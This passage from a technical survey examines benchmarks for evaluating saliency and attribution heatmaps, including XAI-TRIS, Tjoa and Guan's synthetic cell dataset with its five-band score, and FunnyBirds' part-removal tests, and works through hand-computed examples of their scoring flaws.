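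Most methods also scored lower with the blurred background than with white noise. Clark, Wilming and Haufe attribute the drop to suppressors. Measured by mass accuracy, the drop was largest in RIGID, but there they also lowered $\alpha$ from 0.575 to 0.375, which makes the shape fainter. XOR offers the cleanest comparison because it is the only one of the four problems with the same $\alpha$ for both backgrounds.

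PatternNet, which extends the Pattern method to neural networks, did well in LIN and best of all in XOR, but poorly when the shapes moved. It learns the typical signal for the whole dataset. In XOR, both shapes appear in the same place in every image, so the mask contains exactly that signal.

### Removing the false positives

Several later papers try to make explanation methods ignore suppressors. Haufe is an author of every such paper discussed here, and of the theory and the benchmark, so independent tests would be welcome.

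Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduce PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. Then it looks up training images similar to that one and computes how strongly each input varies together with the linear model's output $\tilde y$:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

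where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. This is the Pattern method applied to one neighbourhood at a time, and it gives zero to $x_2$ in the two-input example for the same reason.

With the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in XOR and RIGID. In RIGID with the blurred background, it matched the edge filters or did worse. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have faint edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the masks, as Arras and colleagues had done for CLEVR-XAI, but Gjølbye's group used separate validation images. PatternLocal also needs training images in which a given position means the same thing in every image, as it often does in medical scans but does not in holiday photographs.

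Because PatternLocal uses covariance with the model's output, it can highlight inputs that the model ignores. Suppose a third input is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model ignores it. It has the same covariance with the output as $x_1$, so PatternLocal marks both equally. In the earlier example of horses and watermarks, a network might use only the watermark, but the horse's pixels would still vary with its output. PatternLocal could then highlight the horse and hide the network's reliance on the watermark. The XAI-TRIS masks count every informative pixel as correct, whether or not the network uses it, so this kind of error never lowers a score.

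Another approach is to whiten the data, which means transforming the inputs so that they are no longer correlated. This should leave nothing for a suppressor to cancel. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five whitening transformations to the 8 by 8 version of the benchmark and trained new networks on the transformed data. Three transformations raised average scores nearly to the level for white noise, though the gain varied considerably between explanation methods.

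The theory suggests the opposite. In the two-input example, those three leave a weight on $x_2$, and only partial regression, one of the two weakest in the experiment, removes it. Partial regression replaces $x_1$ with what remains after predicting it from $x_2$. The classifier used to perform this subtraction itself, so the prediction still depends on the original $x_2$, but now through a step that the heatmap doesn't cover. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

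Martin and Haufe go further by using causal knowledge. They modify the Shapley value to set the other inputs by intervention instead of only observing them. In the diabetes example, setting the blood sugar reading removes its dependence on both breakfast and the disease. Breakfast then carries no information about diabetes, so its Shapley value is zero. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph. It also explains the label rather than any particular network's output, so it addresses only the question about the data.

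*Feature salience* casts doubt on an assumption behind all these remedies, that heatmaps go wrong by following too closely what the network has learned. The experiment trained three groups of networks on photographs of cats and dogs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. For the first group, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. For the second group it appeared on half of each, and for the third on none. The first group clearly relied on the watermark, because its score for separating the classes (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images in which the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group scored 0.89 in either case.

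Five explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, assigned each pixel in the watermark area about twice the average relevance when a test image had the watermark, whichever group the network came from. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark or had seen it equally often in both classes accounted for 2% to 3%. The ratios were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

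This pattern fits neither side of the dispute. If heatmaps followed information about the label, or the network's reliance on the watermark, the first group should have differed clearly from the second. How the picture was stored mattered most. When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels, the pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it.

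XAI-TRIS can't detect this fault when the shape is the most conspicuous thing in the image, as in RIGID, because the mask then covers the same pixels that are conspicuous. Adding an equally visible shape that appears in both classes at random, and leaving it out of the mask, would make the mask differ from the conspicuous pixels.

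## Three levels of relevance: object body and distinguishing feature

The binary masks of XAI-TRIS give all four blocks of a T or an L the same value, although the fourth block matters most for telling the two shapes apart. One remedy is a third level of relevance, which Tjoa and Guan used in the dataset they built for *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020; longer journal version 2022). Their ground truth is 0 on the background, 0.4 on the body of the object (they call this localization) and 0.9 on the feature that distinguishes its class.

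The images show artificial cells of the biological kind, on three types of background. There are ten classes:

| Classes | Image | Main difference within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | round cell | plain, with a bar, or with a plus sign inside |
| 3, 4, 5 | rectangular cell | colour of the border |
| 6, 7, 8 | round cell with tails | one, three or eight tails |
| 9 | background only | no cell |

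The program draws each cell part by part and writes the ground truth at the same time, so nobody has to outline the parts by hand. The earlier an8Flower dataset of artificial flowers also has masks for the distinguishing parts, but no separate level for the rest of the object.

Tjoa and Guan fine-tuned three networks on 6,400 images and tested them on 1,600 others. Average accuracy was 98.0% for AlexNet, 98.6% for VGG and 95.1% for ResNet-34. They then compared eight explanation methods. Four are the gradient (called Saliency, with only positive values), Gradient×Input, Guided Backprop and Deconvnet. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backprop one. DeepLift traces how the network's activations differ from those for a reference image. DeepLiftShap and GradientShap average over several reference images. Tjoa and Guan left out Integrated Gradients because it ran too slowly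 on ResNet.

### From a heatmap to five bands

Their five-band score turns each heatmap into a map of whole numbers from −2 to 2 and compares it with the ground truth pixel by pixel:

1. Add up the three colour values at each pixel.
2. Divide the heatmap by its largest absolute value, so that every pixel lies between −1 and 1.
3. Choose two thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$, and assign each value $h$ to a band:

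$$
\text{band}(h) = \begin{cases} 2 & h > t_2 \\ 1 & t_1 < h \le t_2 \\ 0 & -t_1 < h \le t_1 \\ -1 & -t_2 < h \le -t_1 \\ -2 & h \le -t_2 \end{cases}
$$

4. Convert the ground truth too: 0.9 becomes band 2, 0.4 becomes band 1, and 0 stays 0. It has no negative bands.
5. Count the pixels. An object pixel in the correct band is a hit (TP), and an object pixel in band 0 is a miss (FN). A pixel in any other wrong band is a false positive (FP), whether it lies on the background or on the object.
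6. Compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero.

7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 56 pairs of thresholds, from 0.3 and 0.5 down to 0.025 and 0.225. Record the average and the best value of each score.

Taken literally, the published definition of a false positive covers every object pixel in a wrong band, including band 0, so a miss would count twice, as a miss and as a false positive. Step 5 counts it only once.

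### Sixteen pixels by hand

Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels with an object of six pixels, two of which form the distinguishing feature:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The table scores six heatmaps at the highest and the lowest pair of thresholds. Each entry gives precision first, then recall.

| Heatmap | Thresholds 0.3 and 0.5 | Thresholds 0.025 and 0.225 |
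|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the ground truth | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| Whole object at one strength | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| Feature only | 1.00, 0.33 | 1.00, 0.33 |
| Exact copy, plus one background pixel at 3.6 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.86, 1.00 |
| Exact copy with all signs reversed | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Every pixel in the image equal | 0.13, 1.00 | 0.13, 1.00 |

(If misses also counted as false positives, the only change would be in the third row, where precision would fall to 0.33.)

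A heatmap that marks all six object pixels evenly and nothing else has a precision of only 0.33, because the four body pixels fall in band 2 instead of band 1 and count as false positives. Making the heatmap fainter doesn't help, because step 2 rescales it to full strength.

Recall is much less strict because it leaves out errors that aren't misses, such as a body pixel in band 2. Even a heatmap that marks the entire image therefore gets a recall of 1.00.

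In the fourth heatmap, a single extreme pixel causes all values to be divided by 3.6, which shrinks the body from 0.4 to 0.11 and the feature from 0.9 to 0.25. At the higher thresholds, both fall into band 0, so all six object pixels become misses even though their values relative to each other are exactly right. Capping the top 0.1% of values, as one of the medical studies mentioned earlier does, would limit this effect in a full-sized image.

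Lowering the thresholds improves the fourth heatmap's score but reduces the exact copy's. After division by 0.9, the copy's body has the value 0.44, which lies in band 1 only if the upper threshold is at least 0.44. This is true for 12 of the 56 threshold pairs. For the other 44, the body moves up to band 2 and precision falls to 0.33. The exact copy therefore has an average precision of 0.48, and a cell with a larger body relative to its feature would score lower.

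Taking the best value over all thresholds avoids this problem, since the copy scores 1.00 at some of them. But Tjoa and Guan take the best precision and the best recall separately, so the two may come from different thresholds, in which case no single threshold produces both.

They also tried their own cap, limiting every value to a tenth of the heatmap's maximum before adding up the colours, and raised the thresholds to match. The scores changed, especially for AlexNet and VGG, but did not consistently improve. This cap disadvantages pixels that respond to only one colour. If some pixel reaches the cap in all three colours, a pixel that reaches it only in red ends up at 0.33. The upper threshold was never below 0.5, so in that case a method that marked a red border only in the red channel could not get the border into band 2.

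### When the image contains no cell

The ground truth for class 9 is zero everywhere. A hit requires an object pixel, so precision and recall are both 0 for any heatmap, even a blank one that matches the ground truth perfectly.

Tjoa and Guan define their averages over all the evaluation images and do not mention leaving out those with no cell. They drew the classes with equal probability, so about 160 of the 1,600 images should have no cell. If they included these images, a perfect method could average only about 0.90, and a method with a precision of 0.44 on images with cells would have a published score of 0.40. The ranking of the methods would stay the same, because these images would score zero for every method.

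Leaving empty images out of precision and recall is the obvious fix, but it gives up a useful test of whether a method can return a blank heatmap when there is nothing to mark. The false positive rate, which Tjoa and Guan also compute, can still be used on these images:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN+\epsilon},$$

where TN counts the background pixels in band 0. Even so, division by the maximum gets in the way. Unless a heatmap is exactly zero everywhere, step 2 gives at least one pixel an absolute value of 1, so faint noise on an empty image can look as strong as a confident explanation. The heatmaps for class 9 generally showed evenly spaced spots, and after rescaling, nobody can tell whether those spots were strong or negligible to begin with.

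It's also debatable whether an empty map is the right answer, because the evidence for "no cell" covers the whole image, as did the evidence for absent watermarks and boxes in earlier benchmarks.

### Edges instead of areas

Most heatmaps had low recall, and the averages for ResNet were very low. The highest precision among the eight methods was barely above 0.4. Tjoa and Guan found blank pixels scattered among the marked ones in the heatmaps. Many methods also highlighted only the edge of a cell, sometimes faintly, and left most of the interior blank. Nearly all of the region with the value 0.4 then counts as missed.

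Saliency on AlexNet had the highest average recall. It surrounds the cell with a halo of high values, which covers much of the cell but also some of the background. Deconvnet had fairly high recall because it covers the image with a grid of spots, some of which happen to land on the cell. It appeared to be the best method on a curve of recall against false positive rate, a result Tjoa and Guan call misleading.

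Of the three networks, AlexNet, the shallowest, tended to produce the densest heatmaps, and ResNet, the deepest, the sparsest. Tjoa and Guan tested whether depth was the cause by adding one to eight convolutional layers to AlexNet, but the scores didn't follow the expected pattern. Input size may be part of the explanation, since ResNet received images of 512 by 512 pixels and the other two received images of 224 by 224.

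Tjoa and Guan recommend Saliency for locating an object when false positives don't matter, and DeepLift, DeepLiftShap or Gradient×Input on VGG or ResNet when only the edges of features are needed. They add that even DeepLift is inconsistent, since its heatmaps for two correctly classified cells with eight tails differed clearly in quality.

The blank interiors are weaker evidence against the methods than the low recall suggests. A network can tell a rectangle with a red border from one with a blue border without using the interior. Tjoa and Guan did not erase the interior to see whether the output changed, so the low recall may come from inaccurate heatmaps or from a ground truth that assigns 0.4 to pixels the networks did not use.

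They designed the maps to match human intuition, and they object to pixel-removal tests because what matters most to a computation may not be what a person finds relevant. A score against these maps therefore largely measures plausibility, even though the images are synthetic. DFKI nevertheless lists the dataset among those with an explicitly specified ground truth, a group it places under fidelity.

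The journal version adds a ninth method, mabCAM, whose average precision and recall are both above 0.8. It is a small network with an extra branch that Tjoa and Guan trained to reproduce the ground-truth maps, so the high agreement is unsurprising. This training does not require the map to show what the network used to choose a class. They also scored mabCAM without the sliding thresholds, because it outputs the three levels directly, so its scores exclude the settings that penalise an exact copy. On one misclassified cell with no tail, it marked part of the edge as a distinguishing feature.

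### Turning negative values positive

DeepLift and DeepLiftShap gave negative values to some pixels in the distinguishing features. Tjoa and Guan say both methods would have much better recall if one took absolute values first. They base this on looking at the heatmaps and report no scores for the change, but the formula guarantees that recall can't fall.

Taking absolute values moves band −2 to band 2 and band −1 to band 1, except for values exactly on a threshold. On the object, some false positives become hits, while pixels in band 0 do not change. On the background, a false positive with a negative value becomes positive but is still a false positive. Hits can only increase, misses stay the same, and false positives can only decrease, so neither precision nor recall can get worse. The sign-reversed heatmap in the table would go from 0.00 to 1.00 on both scores at the higher thresholds.

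An improvement therefore wouldn't show that the negative values were mistakes. Suppose a network correctly identifies a plain round cell that has a small bump on its border. The bump looks a little like a tail, so it may count against "plain cell", and an accurate heatmap would give it a negative value. The ground truth can't record this, and taking absolute values would hide it. Tjoa and Guan sensibly ask anyone who takes absolute values to test the effect experimentally.

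Signs also cause trouble earlier, when step 1 adds the values of the colour channels. For a cell with a red border, Guided Grad-CAM gave negative values to the green and blue channels, which makes sense because more green or blue would make the border less red. But a pixel with 0.6 in red and −0.3 in each of the other two channels sums to 0 and counts as a miss. Tjoa and Guan suspect that this step lowered Guided Grad-CAM's scores.

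### Do 0.4 and 0.9 mean anything?

The two values, if read as quantities, imply that a feature pixel matters 2.25 times as much as a body pixel. Nothing in the images or the networks supports that ratio. By contrast, *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018) uses artificial images of ellipses, circles and squares, and scores each image with a formula to which ellipses contribute 0.6, circles 0.3 and squares nothing. An ellipse therefore counts twice as much as a circle in the score. However, the classification task is only to decide whether an image's score is above or below the median, so a network trained on it need not preserve the ratio.

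The five-band score doesn't use the ratio either. Step 4 replaces 0.9 and 0.4 with bands 2 and 1, so 0.8 and 0.1 would have worked equally well. The score also makes little use of the order of the levels, so they are in effect three categories. A body pixel in band 2, only one band too high, counts as the same error as one in band −2. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, in their work on interventions, criticise the mosaic benchmark of Arias-Duart and colleagues for testing where relevance falls and neglecting its magnitude. Tjoa and Guan's score discards most of the information about magnitude that their third level seems to add.

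One could test the order directly by measuring how often a feature pixel has a higher value than a body pixel, and how often a body pixel has a higher value than a background pixel, with ties counting as half. These are the results for four of the heatmaps from the 16-pixel example:

| Heatmap | Feature above body | Body above background |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole object at one strength | 0.50 | 1.00 |
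| Feature only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exact copy, plus one extreme pixel | 1.00 | 0.90 |

This needs no thresholds and no division by the maximum, and one extreme pixel lowers one score by only a tenth. It also separates failing to single out the feature from failing to find the body, which the five-band score combines. Any mistakes in the map would still affect the scores.

Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that there may be no unique way to define the map, and they let users edit the code that draws it. One reason is that a distinguishing feature depends on the comparison. The horizontal stroke of a plus sign distinguishes its cell from a plain one, but only the vertical stroke distinguishes it from a cell with a bar. A plain round cell is even harder to mark, because its empty interior is what distinguishes it from the other two. The published algorithm gives that interior only 0.4, while the border,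 which all three types of cell have, gets 0.9.

Domeniconi and colleagues call the ground truth for real-world images "fundamentally ill-defined", because the correct explanation depends on what the network has learned. Artificial cells reduce this problem, but a network may still count tails on only one side or check only one stretch of border.

### A three-level map filed as binary

In their 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues put Tjoa and Guan's dataset in the binary group, although they describe its maps as "discrete-valued". They don't explain this choice, and maps with three values would fit their multivalue group better.

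The most likely reason is how Tjoa and Guan score their heatmaps. They count every pixel as correct or incorrect, then compute precision and recall as they would for an ordinary mask. They write that they have created "pseudo-binary conditions". It may also be a mistake, since the review's text and table disagree on how many benchmarks are binary.

The classification can mislead readers about how heatmaps score. In the 16-pixel example, a heatmap covering exactly the right object had a precision of 0.33, but a reader who takes the dataset for a binary benchmark would expect it to score perfectly.

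Two ordinary masks, one for the whole object and one for the feature inside it, would hold the same information as the three levels. They would be nested, like the masks in CLEVR-XAI, and mass accuracy could be computed separately for each. The heatmap that marks the whole object evenly would score 1.00 on the object and 0.33 on the feature, and the feature-only heatmap would score 1.00 on both. A user who only wants to find the cell could use just the object score.

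## Object parts as the unit of relevance

Tjoa and Guan chose their levels of relevance by hand. A benchmark can avoid this by treating each part of an object as a unit, removing the parts one at a time and recording how the tested network responds. An early part-based benchmark, an8Flower, took only the first step, marking the part that defines the class with a binary mask.

### Flowers that differ in one part

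Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, rendered artificial flowers in three versions:

- six classes that differ only in the colour of the flower
- twelve classes, with the same six colours on either the flower or the stem
- two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem

They rendered each class from 40 viewpoints, cropped each picture five ways and rotated each crop by five angles, which gave 1,000 images per class. To score a heatmap, they binarized it at a series of thresholds and computed the IoU with the part mask at each. Their own explanation method had the highest average IoU.

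As with earlier masks, the network may need only part of the marked region, such as a single petal. In the version with balls and thorns, it may also recognise a thorny plant by the absence of balls. An accurate heatmap would then highlight the bare flower and miss the mask completely.

### Birds assembled from five parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, derive each part's importance from the network's behaviour. Their rendered birds have a neutral body and five variable parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 at random as the species to classify, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

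The renderer can leave out any part cleanly, but an ordinary classifier might respond oddly to a bird without a beak because its training images contained none. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five random parts from each image in half of the training set, so that birds with missing parts would be normal inputs. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so the training labels include every species that has all the remaining parts.

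Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance by intervention, as the drop in the network's score for the correct species when the part disappears. If the score is 12 for the complete bird and 7 without the beak, the beak's importance is 5. To compare a heatmap with these values, the software adds up the heatmap over each part:

$$PI_j = \sum_{p \in S_j} r_p,$$

where $S_j$ contains the part's pixels and a margin of two pixels around them. Some tests need a yes or no for each part instead. For these, a part counts as important if its sum exceeds a certain percentage of the heatmap's total.

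| Test | What a good heatmap does |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | marks all the parts in at least one set that is enough to identify the species |
| Preservation check | marks parts that, kept alone, leave the prediction unchanged |
| Deletion check | marks parts whose joint removal changes the prediction |
| Distractibility | leaves out anything whose removal lowers the score by less than 5% |
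| Single deletion | ranks the parts in the same order as the measured drops |
| Target sensitivity | highlights different parts when asked about different species |

The first three tests reward a heatmap that marks everything, so Hesse and colleagues average them and then average the result with distractibility. They call the outcome completeness. Single deletion gives the correctness score,

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n,$$

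where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between part sums and measured drops in image $n$. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation.

Target sensitivity, which gives the contrastivity score, uses two other species. Each shares two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs don't overlap. Each species' heatmap should put more relevance on the parts that species shares with the bird than the other species' heatmap does. The chance level is again 0.5.

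### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, and the table shows nine of them. ViT is a vision transformer, and Rollout traces the attention inside it. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores.

| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
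| BagNet's own heatmaps | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LRP for transformers, ViT | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE, ViT | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Rollout, ViT | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
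| LIME, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Among methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients had the best average score. Taking the absolute values of its attributions raised its completeness slightly but lowered its contrastivity on all three networks (from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT), so the negative values evidently help separate one species from another.

Every method was weak on correctness, where the highest score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. The zeros mark tests that could not be run, because Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a yes/no map with no part scores, and Rollout gives the same heatmap for every class. Including these zeros lowers LIME's mean to 0.30, although its completeness score is close to that of Integrated Gradients.

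### When either of two parts is enough

Measuring importance by removing one part at a time fails when parts can stand in for each other. Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, and either is enough:

| Image | Score for the species |
|---|---|
| Complete bird | 10 |
| Without the beak | 10 |
| Without the tail | 10 |
| Without both | 2 |

The beak and the tail each get an importance of 0, although removing both destroys the prediction. The opposite error occurs when the network needs both parts. Removing either one then lowers the score by 8, so the two importances add up to 16, even though removing both also lowers the score by only 8.

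An accurate heatmap can get a low correctness score because of this. Suppose removing the wings, feet or eyes of this bird lowers the model's score by 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, respectively. A heatmap that ranks the beak and tail equal first, followed by the wings, feet and eyes, has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the measured drops. Its correctness is therefore 0.21, far below chance.

The completeness tests handle the case better, because the synthetic data check accepts any sufficient set, and the deletion check removes all the marked parts together. But distractibility goes by single removals, and by that standard all five parts are unimportant. Ignoring background objects, the scores are:

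| Parts marked important | Synthetic data check | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Beak and tail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The right answer comes first, but it loses points for marking parts that the deletion check requires it to mark.

This problem is probably common in FunnyBirds, because its 50 species use only a small fraction of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. For any species, eight other combinations differ only in the tail, and the chance that at least one of them is among the other 49 species is about 14%. So about 86% of species can still be identified without the tail, and the share is higher for every other part. In these cases, the training label is the same with and without the part, so the training that makes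 removal a normal input also teaches the network to manage without any single part. The score can still fall when a part is removed, because the benchmark measures it before converting it to a probability, but training on these labels does not push the drops to reflect what the network relies on.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each part acts on its own. They argue that every explanation has to simplify, since the only complete account of a network is the network itself, and that most heatmaps already give each feature a separate number. This justifies using one number per part, but not the numbers that single deletion produces. Equal positive values for the beak and tail would be as simple as two zeros and less misleading. Getting those values requires removing parts in combination and splitting the credit between them, as Shapley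 values do.

The assumption may also explain BagNet's first place. BagNet adds up separate scores for small patches, so its parts act almost independently, which Hesse and colleagues suggest as a reason for its success. Its lead may therefore come from how well its heatmaps fit the test's assumption, as well as from their quality.

### Large parts collect more relevance

Adding up pixels favours large parts. With the same value $c$ at every pixel, a heatmap gives each part the sum

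$$PI_j = c\,|S_j|,$$

so it ranks the parts by area. Its correctness score then depends only on whether the network relies more on large parts. That is likely here, because tails and wings have the most variants and so carry the most information about the species, and they are presumably also larger than eyes and beaks. A heatmap that contains no information could therefore score above 0.5.

The bias can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose an eye covers 100 pixels and a wing 2,000, and the heatmap gives 1.0 to each eye pixel and 0.1 to each wing pixel. The sums are 100 for the eye and 200 for the wing, so the wing ranks higher, although the eye stands out in the heatmap.

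Whether this is a mistake depends on the explanation method. With Integrated Gradients, the sum over a part is its total contribution to the output, which may rightly be large for a large part. The sum of Grad-CAM's values has no such meaning, and it mixes strength with area. Averaging per pixel removes the effect of area but understates the contribution of a large part in which many pixels each contribute a little.

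The published scores are weak evidence that area matters. RISE, which produces smooth, coarse heatmaps, has the highest correctness on ViT, followed by Rollout, whose heatmaps don't depend on the species being explained. But RISE scored only 0.56 on ResNet-50, and the published table lacks the obvious control, a uniform heatmap. Target sensitivity avoids the area bias because it compares the same parts in two heatmaps.

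### When does a part count as important?

With the percentage cut-off, a part's size again affects whether it counts as important. An example in the appendix of *FunnyBirds* uses a cut-off of 0.02, presumably 2% of the heatmap's total. The images have 256 by 256 pixels, so a uniform heatmap would mark every part larger than about 1,300 pixels as important, and no others.

Negative relevance values can make the cut-off meaningless. If relevance sums to 5 over the beak, 4 over the wings and −8.9 over the background, the total is 0.1 and the 2% cut-off is 0.002. A part with a sum of 0.01 then counts as important. If the total is negative, the cut-off is negative too, so even a part with zero relevance passes.

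Hesse and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off automatically, at the point that best balances distractibility against the other completeness tests. This avoids applying a fixed value to methods it doesn't suit, but the benchmark then chooses the cut-off using the same scores it reports. *ConEx* (2026) still uses the same part sums and percentage cut-off.

How a researcher turns an explanation into part scores can affect its score more than the explanation itself, as ProtoPNet shows. This network compares patches of an image with stored patches from the training set. *FunnyBirds* represented each match by a bounding box and reported a correctness of 0.24, the lowest of any method to which the test could be applied. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to ProtoPNet's odd notion of similarity and its poor localisation. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical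 parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the published code and, after fixing it, obtained a score of 0.75 with the same boxes.

They also object to the boxes. One box covered almost the whole bird, so the eyes scored 333, although the underlying similarity map gave them 0. The table compares the two representations after the correction.

| ProtoPNet, corrected code | Bounding boxes | Similarity maps |
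|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Boxes outperform similarity maps only on the three tests where marking many parts raises the score. A correctness of 0.83 would have beaten all the other methods in the original comparison. Averaging the three dimensions gives about 0.69 for the boxes and 0.74 for the similarity maps, instead of the published 0.48.

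Variation between training runs is much smaller than that, but large enough to make close rankings uncertain. When Hesse and colleagues retrained several networks, the overall mean changed by at most 0.039, but the deletion check changed by up to 0.126 on ViT. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its new method leads by 3.4% on completeness and 2.1% on contrastivity, averaged over three networks, and stays within 1.5% of the best method on correctness. Comparing methods on the same trained network removes some noise, but leads this small still need to be checked on retrained networks.

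### What a part score hides

Any two heatmaps with the same total on the beak get the same beak score, even if one highlights the tip and the other the base, or one contains +50 and −50 where the other is blank. Hesse and colleagues accept this loss of detail because people recognise a flamingo by its curved beak and pink wings, not by single pixels. That is a good reason to present explanations in terms of parts, but it also means that a method can be wrong about every pixel inside a part and still get a full score.

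The part score also doesn't show which property of a part mattered. The wings differ in shape, colour or both, and removing them removes shape and colour together.

### Silhouettes, curves and tables

In their September 2026 work on interventions, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed colour from FunnyBirds by merging the part masks into white silhouettes on black. Species that differ only in colour have identical silhouettes, so the team kept one species from each such group, which reduced the 50 classes to 47. They dropped the duplicates instead of merging them so that every class would keep the same number of images. A ResNet-50 trained on the silhouettes reached an F1 score of 0.89. The team points out that the network's mistakes don't invalidate the ground truth, because the measured importances describe the network as it is.

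Removing a part is less clean here than in the original. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set the part's pixels to black. If the part is a tail that sticks out, the result is the silhouette of a bird without a tail. But an eye or a folded wing inside the body's outline is invisible in the silhouette, so blackening its pixels leaves a hole in the bird, and any drop in the score is a response to that hole.

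They also compare heatmaps with the ground truth differently. They give every pixel of a part that part's full importance, scale both maps to a total of 1 and add up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. This sum, called similarity, is 1 for identical maps. The method creates its own size bias. Suppose the eye has an importance of 4 and covers 100 pixels, while the wing has an importance of 1 and covers 2,000. Before scaling, the ground truth totals 400 for the eye and 2,000 for the wing, so the wing makes up 83% of the total although it is a quarter as important. A heatmap that spreads 4 units evenly over the eye and 1 over the wing matches the parts' contributions exactly, yet its similarity is only 0.37. Dividing each part's importance by its number of pixels would fix this.

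Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to two other kinds of data. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre, so a missing tail changes one stretch of the curve. For tabular data, they used three numerical inputs and measured importance by lowering one input by a hundredth of its range. They count nine methods, including two variants of T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series. KernelSHAP is the general-purpose version, and LORE explains a prediction through simple rules. The table gives average similarity.

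| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, regions | not tested | 0.39 | not tested |
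| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

They conclude that no method is reliably faithful across all three. The silhouette averages don't represent typical images well, however. For the three gradient-based methods, the standard deviation is about 0.43, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, so most images must have scored near 0 or near 1. The ranking also depends on the metric. LIME is last on similarity but first on the other two measures, one of which mainly tests whether a heatmap separates relevant pixels from random ones. LIME's patches easily separate a white bird from a black background.

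The gradient's score of 0.98 on tables follows almost directly from the definition, because the change in output after a tiny step in one input is the gradient, apart from a constant factor. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift instead explain how the output differs from the output for a reference input of zero, so their lower scores aren't evidence that they do this badly.

### Photographs with labelled parts

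Nobody can re-render a photograph of a bird without its beak, but some photograph collections have part labels. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. It marks 15 points on each bird, such as the crown, throat and tail, and lists attributes such as eye colour. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses these points to compute a purity score for the parts its networks learn.

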